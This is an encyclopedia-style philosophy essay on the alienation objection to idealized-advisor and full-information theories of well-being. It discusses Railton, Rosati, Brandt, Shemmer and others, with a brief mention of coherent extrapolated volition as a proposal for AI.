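# The alienation objection to idealized advisors and extrapolated values

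## Asking what a better-informed self would want

The alienation objection is a criticism of theories that explain what is good for a person, or what she really values, by what an improved version of her would want. The improved version knows more than she does, reasons without error and has pictured her options vividly. The objection is that a version improved far enough may be a stranger to her, and a stranger's wishes have no special authority over how her life should go. Philosophers discuss it mostly in work on well-being, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it, and in work on reasons for action. It has also come up in debates over proposals to have an artificial intelligence act on what people would want if they knew more.

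Philosophers turned to improved versions of people because people make mistakes. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams concluded that it is much more natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has one. The man's belief and desire would fully explain his drinking it, and Williams considered saying that he has a reason on that ground, but decided that talk of reasons also concerns how well a person is deliberating.

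The man wants to drink what is in the bottle, and he wants gin. If he learns what the bottle holds, he stops wanting its contents but still wants gin. The correction plainly helps him because it removes an error that stood between him and something he already cared about. Nobody would say he had become a different person by learning this and putting the bottle down.

Mistakes can also leave people without desires that they would be better off having. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples. A woman is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. Another person would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want to. The marriage would not benefit the woman, and eating pineapple would benefit the other person, so in both cases informed desires look like a better guide than actual ones.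 The pineapple case is a little further from the person's actual desires than the petrol case, though, because the person has no existing desire for pineapple and would start to want it only on tasting it.

### How far the correction can go

On a full-information account, a person's good is what she would want, for herself as she is, if she knew everything relevant about her options. In *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) traces how philosophers arrive at this account from the simple view that what is good for me is whatever I desire. The simple view fails when I desire a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so they ask what I would desire if I had full information about the drug and the consequences of taking it.

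That correction is modest, but it leads to others. A person can know everything about one career and still choose badly because she knows nothing about the alternatives, so many theorists want her to be informed about all of them. (Shemmer doubts, in passing, that this step is needed.) She must also be able to understand the information, or it won't help her. Even then, someone choosing between two films needs to know how each would affect her, and only a person who has experienced a film knows that. After all these corrections, she has full information about every life open to her, the capacity to understand it all, experience of having lived each of those lives, and no tendency to err in choosing means to her ends.

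Each addition fixes a real defect in the previous version, and it is hard to say which one a sensible person should have rejected. But Shemmer reports the complaint that the fully informed self now differs so much from the actual one that its desires seem to have little bearing on the actual one's good. Suppose an uneducated labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and known the joy of proving complicated theorems. That self's wish to tackle a hard problem is almost no evidence of what a good life would be for the labourer. Peter Railton's repair makes the informed self an advisor and asks what it would want the labourer to want. This at least removes the absurd instruction to prove theorems, but it leaves the advisor as remote from the labourer as before.

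In the petrol case, it was easy to name the desire that the correction served. For the labourer, it may be hard to find one beyond a very general wish that his life go well. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such a general wish is enough to make the advisor's verdicts his own.

Williams limited how far this process can go, though he did not say exactly where the limit lies. A person can have a reason without knowing it because he is ignorant of some fact, but the fact's relevance to what he is doing has to be "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise we say only that he would have a reason if he knew. On the other hand, Williams held that deliberation includes imagination, which can create desires as well as dissolve them, and he saw "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He did not mind the vagueness, since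 he thought the idea of having a reason is itself that vague. It is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to get a definite answer about a person's good from informed desires.

Loeb (1995) attributes the resilience of full-information theories to two intuitions about a person's values, one about knowledge and the other about motivation, and argues that no single theory can adequately accommodate both. The intuition about knowledge favours adding all the information there is. But if a person's good must also retain some power to motivate her, there is a reason to add less.

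The idea is at least as old as Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick worried that some kinds of conduct alter a man's desires until he prefers his lesser good and lives out "the life of a contented pig". To avoid this problem, he wrote, one would have to define a man's good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. John Rawls (1971) spoke of the plan a person would choose after reviewing the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry the plan out. Richard Brandt (1979) asked what a person would prefer after "cognitive psychotherapy", by which he meant repeatedly and vividly confronting one's desires with the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is to use that test to weigh an offer from Los Angeles. John Harsanyi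 (1982) also required the greatest possible care in reasoning and a favourable state of mind, and Railton (1986) treated the informed self as an advisor to the actual person. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, named these views "Ideal Advisor" theories and became their best-known critic.

### Stipulating a better self, or growing one

The phrase "what she would want if she knew more" can describe two different operations, which Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) distinguish in a post on the forum LessWrong. An idealized agent is a version of the person with certain improved features, such as logical omniscience and infinite speed of thought. An extrapolated agent is what the person would be like if she underwent certain changes or experiences. An extrapolated agent need not be ideal in any way, but it has to come from the original person by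 a specified process, while a theorist can arrive at an idealized agent by any route.

The difference between idealizing and extrapolating doesn't matter for the man with the bottle. Whether we stipulate a version of him who knows about the petrol or work out what he would want after sniffing it, he puts the bottle down. The difference matters a good deal for the labourer. We idealize him by describing a man like him who understands every life open to him, then consulting the attitudes of whoever fits that description. We extrapolate him by following him through something like ten years of evening classes. What he ends up caring about might depend on whether he meets a gifted teacher or a cruel one in the second year.

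Idealization and extrapolation can therefore go wrong in different ways. An idealization specifies an end state but leaves open whether the actual person could reach it. An extrapolation specifies a process of change, but many such processes are possible, and some include experiences that few people would trust to improve anyone's values. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that some ideal advisor theories extrapolate rather than idealize, and they use "ideal" loosely for both. This loose usage causes no problems until someone asks whether the resulting values are still the person's own.

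### What the values are for

How much alienation matters depends on what the idealized or extrapolated wants are used for. One use is to define a person's good. According to the subjectivists about well-being whom Sobel defends, a desire of the right sort makes a thing good for the person who has it. Another use is to define a person's reasons for action. These can differ from her good, since she can have reason to knowingly sacrifice herself for others. Sobel accordingly suggests that a person's own well-being supplies only some of her reasons, though in ordinary people a powerful part of them. A more ambitious use is to explain value in general, as David Lewis did by appealing to what people would be disposed to value under full imaginative acquaintance.

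Extrapolated wants can also be used more modestly, only as evidence of what is of value to a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, should act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Muehlhauser and Williamson read CEV as using extrapolated wants in this evidential way. They argue that such a procedure, applied to one person, is meant to help a machine find out with reasonable accuracy what is of value to her. It does not define what it is for something to be of value to her.

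A definition has to give a plausible answer every time, so one clear case of an alien advisor is enough to refute it. The same case only lowers confidence in a procedure for gathering evidence. That is only slightly reassuring to people who want to use the procedure, because somebody intends to act on its output.

### The objection in steps

Murphy (1999) summarizes Rosati's charge as the claim that what a person needs in order to assess possible ways of life would change her so much that her new desires would not be normative for the person she actually is. Murphy compares this to an old complaint about Rawls's political theory, that the decisions of imaginary contractors do not bind real people. The charge gives the following argument against full-information accounts of a person's good:

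1. Something can be good for a person only if it is suitably connected with what she does or could care about.
2. On a full-information account, a person's good is what she would want, for herself as she is, if she knew everything relevant about her options.
3. To know everything relevant about her options, she would need experiences, intellect and emotional capacities that she lacks.
4. Gaining these could change her so much that what she then wanted for her actual self had no suitable connection with anything the actual person does or could care about.
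5. So, on a full-information account, something could be good for a person without any suitable connection to what she does or could care about.
6. This contradicts the requirement in step 1, so the full-information account is false.

The requirement in step 1 is called internalism about a person's good. Defenders of ideal-advisor theories tend to accept it, which gives the argument its force. Railton, for example, called a conception of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if that good might fail to engage him. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo aims to recover a basic constraint on theories of well-being from this phrase.

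The argument depends on what "could" means. On a generous reading, a person could care about whatever she would care about after becoming her own advisor. The change described in step 4 can then never break the connection, so the argument fails, but internalism becomes so weak that it excludes almost nothing. On a strict reading, she could care only about what her present motives already lead to. Step 4 is then easy to believe, but internalism becomes doubtful because it may rule out the pineapple. The objection needs a reading that allows the pineapple but excludes the theorems.

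A defender can also require the advisor to know less. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, observes that her arguments apply only if full information means all there is to know about the options. If it meant all that the person herself is capable of knowing, step 3 would fail, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept the resulting account. But the person may be unable to grasp some of what matters about a life, and then her good would depend on a judgement made without it.

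### Three kinds of alienation

"Alienation" covers several complaints, and a reply to one may not answer the others. The three-way division below is for ease of explanation and is not an established classification.

*Failure to engage* is the case in which the advice leaves the actual person cold. Norlin's example is someone who freely points out her friends' faults and who lacks empathy: her advisor has to feel the friends' discomfort in order to understand it, and she may be no more moved by the advisor's wishes than a chocolate-hater is by those of an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate. (Whether real people would in fact shrug off such advice is an empirical matter, as Norlin says.)

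In a *failure of recognition*, the actual person cannot understand the values or see their appeal, as when the labourer hears a patient explanation of why a theorem is beautiful and cannot understand it. Williams allowed that people sometimes act on the word of an authority they trust, believing there is a reason without knowing what it is, so the labourer might still take the advice and be moved by values he does not understand.

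A *failure of ownership* occurs when idealization replaces a person's values instead of developing them. Shemmer describes a man whose fully informed self has undergone a religious conversion, which the facts permitted but did not require, and wants him to convert too. If nothing in the man's outlook was tending towards that faith, he may understand it, and even feel its attraction, but still deny that it shows what he valued all along.

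The numbered argument applies most directly to failures of engagement. To cover the other two, its opening requirement would have to be that a person's good is something whose appeal she could come to see, or something that her own values could grow into. The second of these versions depends on how the values developed, which can't be checked for an advisor whom a philosopher has merely stipulated, because that advisor has no history.

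## How an idealized advisor is constructed

A stipulated advisor has no history, but there is a procedure for constructing one. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes the version that Shemmer considers the best developed. Railton wanted to show that a person's good depends on natural facts, which can be studied empirically, so he began with ordinary wants.

Railton calls a person's wants, conscious or not, her *subjective interests*, and compares them with tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to me because of what sugar is like, what I am like and the conditions in which I taste it. In the same way, facts about an object, about me and about the situation together make me want the object. He calls these facts the *reduction basis* of the want. They are objective, but they do not yet amount to my good, since they underlie my foolish wants as much as my sensible ones.

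To correct for this, Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete information, including the relevant laws of nature, about A's body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history. This idealized version of A, called A+, also never errs in choosing means to his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ found himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer is A's *objectified subjective interest*.

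Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and wants to settle his stomach. Lonnie craves milk because it is familiar. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated as well as homesick, that milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, and that clear fluids would soon help with both complaints. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the fluids. Given all this, he might want himself to want clear fluids instead of milk if he were in Lonnie's place. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and perks up. Railton thinks we can explain the difference between the two men by saying that Tad's wants matched his interests better.

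Other theorists idealize the actual person differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists proposals that range from only removing relevant false beliefs to making the person ideally virtuous. Railton improves the person's cognition but does not require A+ to have good values.

### Does the advisor make the fluids good?

Railton thinks Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids because they are good for Lonnie, though it is natural to read Railton as holding the reverse. Facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes, his ability to acquire new tastes and the available drinks give him an *objective interest* in clear fluids, and this interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would have the wish. On this view, something is good for a person if and only if it would satisfy such an interest. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If a sample of uranium has a one-in-five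 chance of decaying at a certain rate, an ideally informed physicist will be one-fifth confident that it will do so, but the laws of physics, not her confidence, explain the chance.

The analogy is of limited help, because physicists can state the laws of decay without mentioning an ideally informed physicist, whereas nobody has comparable laws for picking out which facts about Lonnie make up his interest. For now we can identify those facts only by asking how Lonnie-Plus would respond to them. Railton hopes that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs might one day let us drop the imaginary person. He also suggests approaching A+ in small steps, since we can say fairly confidently what Lonnie would want if he learned one more fact, and a large change in belief is a series of small ones. But this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the final result, which Railton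 admits is "a big 'if'". The labourer's case raises the same difficulty, because his values might depend on which teacher he met first.

Lonnie is also an easy case because clear fluids are a means to something he already wants. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers an interest that serves no further interest. David, who is also miserable abroad, wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks whether we can tell that the idealized David would want him to go. If we can't, Zhuang argues, David's good seems to rest on what he thinks is good for him, and the account is circular. If we infer the answer from David's present tastes, his good is no longer independent of his psychology. And if we rely on the idealized David's tastes, it is unclear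 why they should have any force for the actual David, who may feel nothing for music.

The charges of circularity and dependence seem answerable. There may be a fact about what the idealized David would want even if nobody can discover it, and Railton required only that a person's good be independent of opinions about it, not of the person's psychology. The worry about the idealized David's tastes, a small version of the alienation objection, is harder to answer. Lonnie's case does not help, since Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus both want Lonnie to feel better.

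### Brandt's procedure has no second self

Railton says that he benefited from Richard Brandt's work on rational desire, though he feared that Brandt would think much of the result wrong-headed. Brandt works directly on the person's own desires and aversions. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt is concerned with intrinsic ones, which would persist even if the person put their consequences out of her mind. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy has to confront them with the facts at an appropriate time. He rules out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because, Sennett explains, any of these might bring in somebody else's values. Velleman (1988) reports a further restriction, that the information must affect particular desires and do so through its content.

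Suppose a woman's parents punished her for playing when she was a child, and she now has an aversion to play. She repeatedly reminds herself that nobody will punish her for it any more. On Brandt's account, the aversion is irrational if it would not survive this treatment. He counts as rational every desire or aversion that would survive it and, in his later formulation, also those it would produce. He can then replace "good" with "rationally desired".

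Many conditioned desires could *conceivably* weaken under enough repetition, so Brandt counts a desire as irrational only so far as repetition "would actually diminish it" (quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*). Brandt accepts the odd consequence that a desire is rational if a person learned it so firmly in childhood that nothing can weaken it. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and his family would then have a rational desire to drink, provided that repeating the facts did not weaken it. He suggests a third class, non-rational desires, for those that repetition does not affect.

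Brandt's procedure stays closer to the actual person than Railton's because it leaves her most stubborn desires unchanged, but for the same reason it gives no grounds for criticizing them. Railton's A+ can want the alcoholic to stop wanting drink even if no amount of information would change the alcoholic's own desire. The difference between the advisor and the person therefore makes it possible to criticize such desires, and a defender who removed it to avoid alienation would lose that.

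### Following an example and taking advice

An ideal self can serve either as an example or as an advisor. Michael Smith held that an action is desirable for someone in certain circumstances if she would want to do it in those circumstances were she fully rational. Overton (1996) points out that this formula can be read in two ways. The action is desirable on the example model if the ideal self would want to do it herself, and on the advice model if she would want the actual person to do it.

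In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert (2016) explains the difference between treating the rational self as an example and as an advisor, using a case that Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player suffers a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Her fully rational self would want to walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player followed this example and walked over, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent. As an advisor, the rational self takes the player's temper into account and wants her to leave the court and calm down.

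Ignorance creates the same problem as anger. Suppose someone wants to see a film this evening but does not know the session times. She has a reason to look them up. Her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up, so on the example model the reason disappears. Cases like this are why Railton asks what A+ would want A to want. A+ already has all the information, so he wants no more for himself, but he might well want to want more if he were in A's place.

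Philosophers call the underlying mistake the conditional fallacy, a label from Shope (1978). A theorist commits it when he defines something by what would be true under some condition and overlooks that bringing about the condition may change the thing he is defining. In the film case, we make the person fully informed to find out what reasons she has, but this removes the ignorance that gave her one of them. Shope argues in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires* that Rawls's and Brandt's definitions are unsatisfactory mainly because they rely on such conditionals.

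The fallacy can also lead to a bad choice on someone else's behalf. Egonsson (2006) imagines a parent buying a record for a daughter who likes hard rock. The parent believes that classical music would give her deeper experiences if she gave it a chance, but knows that she would never go through the training needed to appreciate it. If the parent follows the daughter's informed preference, it seems they should buy the classical record, which she may well never play.

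Some theories that use an advisor still commit the conditional fallacy. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, criticizes Kate Manne's view that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had reasoned with her. Hyun's Ms. Introvert is lonely and has an excellent reason to call an old friend who is in town. But any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking to the advisor she would not want to call anyone. Manne's general reply to such cases is that a very short conversation may be enough. This works for a man who needs only a hint to check what is in his glass, but even the shortest conversation would exhaust Ms. Introvert. Railton avoids this problem because A+ forms his wish about A without talking to him.

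Robert Johnson, whom Tubert quotes, objects that the advice model connects reasons with advice but no longer with motivation. The squash player's rational self wants the player to leave the court, but this doesn't mean that anyone, rational or not, wants to leave it.

### Four readings of "would want me to want"

Shemmer thinks Railton's formula is still unclear because it does not specify what standards my informed self should use to decide what to want for me. For example, John's desire that his neighbour clean their common path more often shows what John's goals are, not what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if my informed self wanted leisure for herself and hard work for me, we should conclude only that she had a perverse desire to see me suffer. Stipulating that she is benevolent would be circular, because benevolence is a concern for my well-being, which the theory is supposed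 to define. Shemmer instead requires that her advice be reasonable, that I could in principle reasonably accept it, and that the procedure give a definite answer.

He then considers four readings. Suppose I am about to drink what I think is gin, but it is actually bitter lemonade, which I dislike.

1. *She wants me, as I am, to want not to drink it.* A moment ago I wanted to drink, and I have learned nothing since. She would therefore be wishing for a sudden, inexplicable break in my psychology, which Shemmer thinks is unreasonable except in extreme cases.
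2. *She wants me to want this on the assumption that I have all her information.* I would then be just like her, and what is good for me would be the same as what is good for her. The advice model was supposed to keep the two apart.
3. *She wants me to want this on the assumption that I know she does.* Now I could change my mind for a reason, but we still have no standard for what she should want.
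4. *She wants me to want this on the same assumption, and only if it would be rational for me to adopt the desire on learning of her wish.* That depends on whether she could justify the desire to me or to somebody I could reasonably trust.

Shemmer rejects all but the last. His argument may be weakest where he rejects the reading that takes Railton at his word. Railton speaks of what A+ would want A to want "or, more generally, to seek", and he allows that Lonnie-Plus may only want to act in a way that would satisfy the new desire. Perhaps A+ is comparing how he would fare in A's place with different wants, not hoping for a miraculous change at a particular moment. Shemmer replies to a similar suggestion, that the wish need never come true because it is only another way of saying what is good for A. He objects that the wish is supposed to determine what is good for A, so it has to make sense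 on its own. But A+ can make the comparison without any prior idea of A's good.

The reading Shemmer keeps also excludes a lot of good advice. My informed self can warn me about petrol, because I could check the evidence and I want to stay alive. But suppose I have only eaten chocolate ice cream, and she has tried vanilla and prefers it. According to Shemmer, her experience caused her preference without justifying it, so she has no grounds for recommending vanilla unless it serves something I already want or should want. He rejects an appeal to my desire for pleasure, because a desire-based theory is meant to explain what pleasure is. If she says mango gives exactly the delight I already seek, nobody can verify that the two feelings are alike. Her preferences may also keep changing as she has new experiences. Only my own desires, together with publicly available information about how to satisfy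 them, provide a stable basis for advice.

By the same reasoning, an informed self could not recommend pineapple to the person in Sobel's example. In Shemmer's own example, a man goes to a James Bond film because he is in the mood for action, but finds while watching that he would have preferred a subtle drama. Nothing he could have learned beforehand required him to change his mind, so his informed self could not reasonably have wanted him to choose the drama.

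In a more serious example, a man hates gay people, but his informed self came to respect them after being stranded on an island with a gay man for two weeks. The informed self thinks prejudice is making the man less happy than he could be, and Shemmer expects readers to agree. But the man would conclude that his informed self had gone mad, and Shemmer finds no justification the man could accept. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the analysis or our intuitions about such cases. He may be too strict, at least about the ice cream, because people often try a dish that a friend with similar tastes liked, and that seems reasonable.

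### Where the actual person constrains the advice

When A+ imagines being in A's "actual condition and circumstances", it matters how much of A's psychology he has to accept as given. He should accept the squash player's temper, but not the desire to drink from a glass that contains petrol. Tubert observes that Smith gives no rule for telling such cases apart, and she proposes one. A motivated desire depends on another desire through reasoning. For example, I want to take the number 5 bus because I want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. An unmotivated desire, such as waking up with a longing for the beach, does not depend on another desire in this way. Tubert's advisor holds fixed the person's unmotivated desires and her capacities, and corrects everything that rests on bad reasoning or false belief. Her answer to Johnson is that this advice is connected with motivation because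 it builds on motives the person already has. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, is still looking for a way to criticize intrinsic desires. He now rejects the answer he gave in *The Moral Problem*, but thinks a better one may come from the metaphysics of agency.

In Railton's construction, Lonnie constrains the result in two ways. Lonnie-Plus, the advisor, is Lonnie with additions, and he considers what to want in Lonnie's place, with Lonnie's stomach, tastes and abilities. Tubert's rule would also constrain the advisor's reasoning. Lonnie-Plus could discard the desire for milk as a remedy, but would have to respect any basic longing for something familiar. Shemmer's surviving reading would finally exclude advice that nobody could justify to Lonnie or to someone he could trust.

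None of these constraints applies while Lonnie is turning into Lonnie-Plus and acquiring desires of his own. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he considers what he would want in A's place, and compares this to how asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. He calls for a "perturbation theory" to correct for such effects but does not supply one. Lonnie-Plus knows exactly how much Lonnie would dislike the clear fluids. But his own desires may affect how heavily he weighs that dislike against a quick recovery, and Railton's procedure does not keep those desires close to Lonnie's.

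## The requirement that a person's good must engage her

Railton himself limited how foreign a person's good can be to that person. In *Facts and values* (1986, reprinted 2003), he discusses generic or non-moral goodness, the kind people disagree about when they argue over which lives are good to lead. He wrote that there must be "a connection" between what is intrinsically good for a person and what would attract him to some extent, "at least if he were rational and aware". He warned that an account that let a person's good leave him unmoved even then would be an "intolerably alienated" conception of it.

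Philosophers usually quote this remark whole, but it contains both a constraint on theories of well-being and a reason for accepting it. The reason is that a good that could not engage someone would be alien to him. This seems to concern an actual person who is unmoved by his supposed good. The constraint, however, concerns how he would respond if he were rational and aware, and he may be neither.

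The constraint also applies only to what is valuable for its own sake. Lonnie's clear fluids are a means to feeling better, so they need not appeal to him.

Fanciullo tests the constraint with the case of Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and toxic, and whose religion only shames and demeans her. It would be absurd to insist that these things are intrinsically good for Ann because work, family and religion are good for most people. Most parties to the debate want to avoid saying this, but they disagree about what is missing in Ann's case.

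Railton's sentence alone doesn't settle the matter, because we know how Ann feels now but not how she would feel if she were rational and aware. Perhaps she has never learned what her reports are for, and would take some pride in them if she knew. In that case the constraint would rightly leave open whether the job is good for her. But "aware" could mean either knowing what the reports are for or knowing everything.

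### Being able to care

In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), published a year after her article on ideal advisors, Rosati describes simple internalism as the view that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. This requirement does little to rule out pointless meetings as good for Ann, since she could probably come to care about them with enough hypnosis or the right drug. Rosati therefore finds simple internalism too weak. It also matters under what conditions a person would care, and whether those conditions matter to her.

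Her alternative is two-tier internalism, which Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains by means of two sets of conditions. *Ordinary optimal conditions* are the ones most of us are in most of the time, when we are not asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion. *Ideally authoritative conditions* are the ones we reach by improving a person's knowledge and rationality until her judgement about her good cannot go wrong. Something is then good for a person only if she meets both of these requirements:

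- In ideally authoritative conditions, she would want it for her actual self, when considering her actual self's situation as someone about to step into it.
- In ordinary optimal conditions, she cares about what she would want in ideally authoritative conditions.

The requirement about ordinary conditions indirectly links a person to a good she can't yet recognize. She may see nothing attractive in a choice, but if she cares what her better-placed self would want, learning that this self favours the choice would give her some motive to make it.

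The result in Ann's case depends on what her ideal self would want for her. If that self would want her to leave her family, the family is not good for her. But suppose her ideal self has studied the religion for a lifetime, has come to admire its discipline and wants Ann to stay. If Ann cares about this self's wishes, her religion meets both requirements even though it shames and demeans her. Two-tier internalism states only a necessary condition, so meeting the requirements doesn't make the religion good for her. But a theory could call the religion good for Ann without violating the constraint, and the constraint should exclude theories of this kind.

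Hawkins objects instead that people disagree about which conditions are authoritative. She borrows from Guy Fletcher the case of Miserable Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. Maud would probably defer to some improved version of herself, perhaps one who had prayed harder. Other people would defer to someone better read. If we fix one set of ideal conditions for everybody, some people will not care what they would want in them. If we let each person choose, the conditions she chooses may not reveal what is good for her. Hawkins also doubts that any conditions a real human being could occupy would reliably reveal all the truths about her good.

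A defender could answer that most people, on reflection, respect wishes based on more information and better reasoning. Hawkins largely grants this, but points out that a necessary condition has to hold for everyone, so Maud alone is a sufficient counterexample.

### Valuing the thing itself

In *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?* (2017), Dale Dorsey formulates a version of the requirement that does not appeal to an ideal self. According to this resonance constraint, a thing is good for someone only if she herself takes the right sort of valuing attitude toward it. If Ann does not value her job, her family or her religion, then none of them is good for her. The constraint also gives a straightforward explanation of why they do not fit her: she sees no value in them.

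Fanciullo notes that the phrase "of the right sort" leaves room for an attitude the person would have under other conditions. He objects to the constraint as people usually understand it, citing people and animals that seem to have a good without valuing it.

One objection to the resonance constraint concerns a person who spends her whole life eating, dancing, reading and playing. She constantly enjoys these experiences but never has the relevant valuing attitude toward them. The constraint seems to imply that her life contains no well-being at all, and so is no better for her than a life spent staring at a wall without emotion. Fanciullo finds it much more plausible that the enjoyment made her life at least somewhat better. He thinks other popular theories face the same problem, because for almost any proposed good we can imagine somebody odd enough not to value it.

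A defender of resonance could accept the result and say that it counts against hedonism, the theory that well-being consists in pleasure or enjoyment. This reply is consistent, but it requires explaining away a strong intuition about the dancing and the reading. The defender could instead count enjoyment as a way of valuing. This accommodates the case, but it makes "valuing" so broad that the constraint is close to the one Fanciullo proposes.

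The other objection concerns human infants, cats and dogs, which don't seem able to value anything. An infant's health and happiness are surely good for it, yet the resonance constraint implies that nothing is good for it. Fanciullo draws here on Eden Lin's *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017) and *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018). One reply is that infants and adults need separate theories of well-being, and Bruckner (2021) and Yelle (2016) have defended views of this kind. Fanciullo answers that we don't seem to mean something radically different when we call happiness good for a baby and good for ourselves. He thinks that only people who already accept something like the resonance constraint have a reason to adopt separate theories.

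The case of infants seems to me the more serious of the two objections, but Fanciullo's answer is less decisive than it looks. He refuses to let others say that infants have a good only in a radically different sense of the word, yet he says this of plants, because plants have no feelings. So he too draws a line below which the word changes its meaning. His line is in a more plausible place, which is a real advantage, but drawing such a line can't be illegitimate in itself.

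### Feeling something in connection with it

Fanciullo thinks two mistakes led from Railton's remark to the resonance constraint. Railton wrote of what a person finds attractive, but the constraint concerns what she values, and valuing is a more sophisticated attitude. Railton also asked only for "a connection" with a person's good, but the constraint requires an attitude directed at the good itself.

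Replacing valuing with desire would accommodate infants and animals, since they have desires. But a desire, as usually understood, is a state that disposes someone to bring something about, and such a state can involve no feeling at all. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees turned off. He sees nothing good in doing so, doesn't want to hear music, and gets no satisfaction from flipping the switches. Turning on a radio does not seem to make him any better off. Ann is in a similar position when she goes to a meeting. She must have some motivation, since she goes, but nothing about the meeting appeals to her.

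According to Fanciullo, both of them lack *affective engagement*, a positive feeling of some kind. This includes felt desires, likes, pleasures, enjoyments and certain moods. His engagement constraint is that a thing is intrinsically good for someone only if her having it involves affective engagement in connection with it. She need not feel anything about the good itself. For example, if someone doesn't value friendship but has had a great deal of joy and affection from his friends, it isn't intolerably alienating to say that the friendships were good for him. Ann gets no such feeling from her job, family or religion, so under the constraint none of the three is intrinsically good for her.

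The looser connection also avoids a puzzle about pleasure. If enjoyment were good for us only when we had a positive attitude toward it, we would have to enjoy our enjoyment for it to be good for us. On Fanciullo's wording, enjoyment qualifies because a positive feeling is already part of it.

But the connection may be too loose. Suppose a colleague makes Ann laugh during the otherwise pointless meetings. Her job now seems to involve some slight positive feeling, so it no longer clearly fails the test. Fanciullo can correctly reply that passing the test doesn't make the job good for her. But the constraint then rules out very little beyond cases in which a person feels nothing good at all.

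The engagement constraint also requires feeling where some people would accept conviction. In a variant of Ann's case, she believes her religion is true and important and stays for that reason, though it still gives her nothing but shame. Her religion could be good for her under the resonance constraint, because she values it, but not under the engagement constraint, unless her conviction carries some positive feeling. David Chalmers has argued that "philosophical Vulcans", imagined beings with no capacity for feeling but with serious intellectual and moral goals, would have moral status. Fanciullo compares their goals to the radio man's urge and doubts that anything could be good for them. I find this hard to accept, because the radio man sees no point in what he does, whereas a Vulcan who wants to prove a theorem or prevent an injustice presumably does.

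Fanciullo intends his constraint for supporters of all the leading theories of well-being. Hedonists can accept it easily. People who think well-being consists in getting what one desires can accept it only if they exclude desires like the radio man's. Objective-list theorists, who hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they desire or enjoy them, have to shorten their lists. They can keep friendship and play, but Fanciullo would remove knowledge, because someone might possess an inane piece of knowledge that he is indifferent to or that even drives him mad. This argument uses a single unusual person to refute a theory, and Fanciullo criticized resonance partly for allowing that. He would say that the refutation is justified here but not in the case of hedonism. Someone who believes that knowledge benefits people regardless of how they feel about it is unlikely to agree.

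### Having a good and choosing one

Hawkins thinks the debate has confused goods that a person has now with goods that she could have later. Her main example, Samia, is much like Ann. Samia writes for a newspaper because she has to make a living. The work gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained, and she sees no value in it. Hawkins cannot imagine what would convince her that writing is intrinsically good for Samia as she is now.

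Hawkins begins with the simple suggestion that something is a basic intrinsic good for a person at a time only if she responds positively to it at that time. Positive responses include sensations, feelings and judgements of value, so the Ann who believes in her joyless religion would meet this condition. But a friendship can be good for me while I am thinking about something else, so Hawkins also accepts an ongoing positive engagement that shows up fairly regularly in conscious responses. For goods that a person doesn't know about, such as the fulfilment of a wish in a distant country, Hawkins requires that the person would have responded positively if she had been aware of them.

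The final formulation thus contains a small idealization, in which we imagine a situation exactly like the real one except that the person is aware of the good in question. We may not also make her wiser or give her the experience of other lives. If Ann already knows all about her job and has no positive response to it, the imagined situation is the same as the real one, and the job is not good for her.

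A hard case for this view is a man so severely depressed that he cannot respond positively to anything. His family loves him and is trying to get him into treatment. Hawkins must say that their love is not intrinsically good for him now, which strikes some people as wrong. She replies that treatment is a good *choice*, because it may lead to a life with many goods, and that the family has strong reasons to keep supporting him. She also thinks her verdict helps explain why depression is so bad, since depression cuts a person off from things that would otherwise benefit him. This seems a fair answer, because much of the objection's force comes from the thought that the family should keep trying, and Hawkins agrees that it should.

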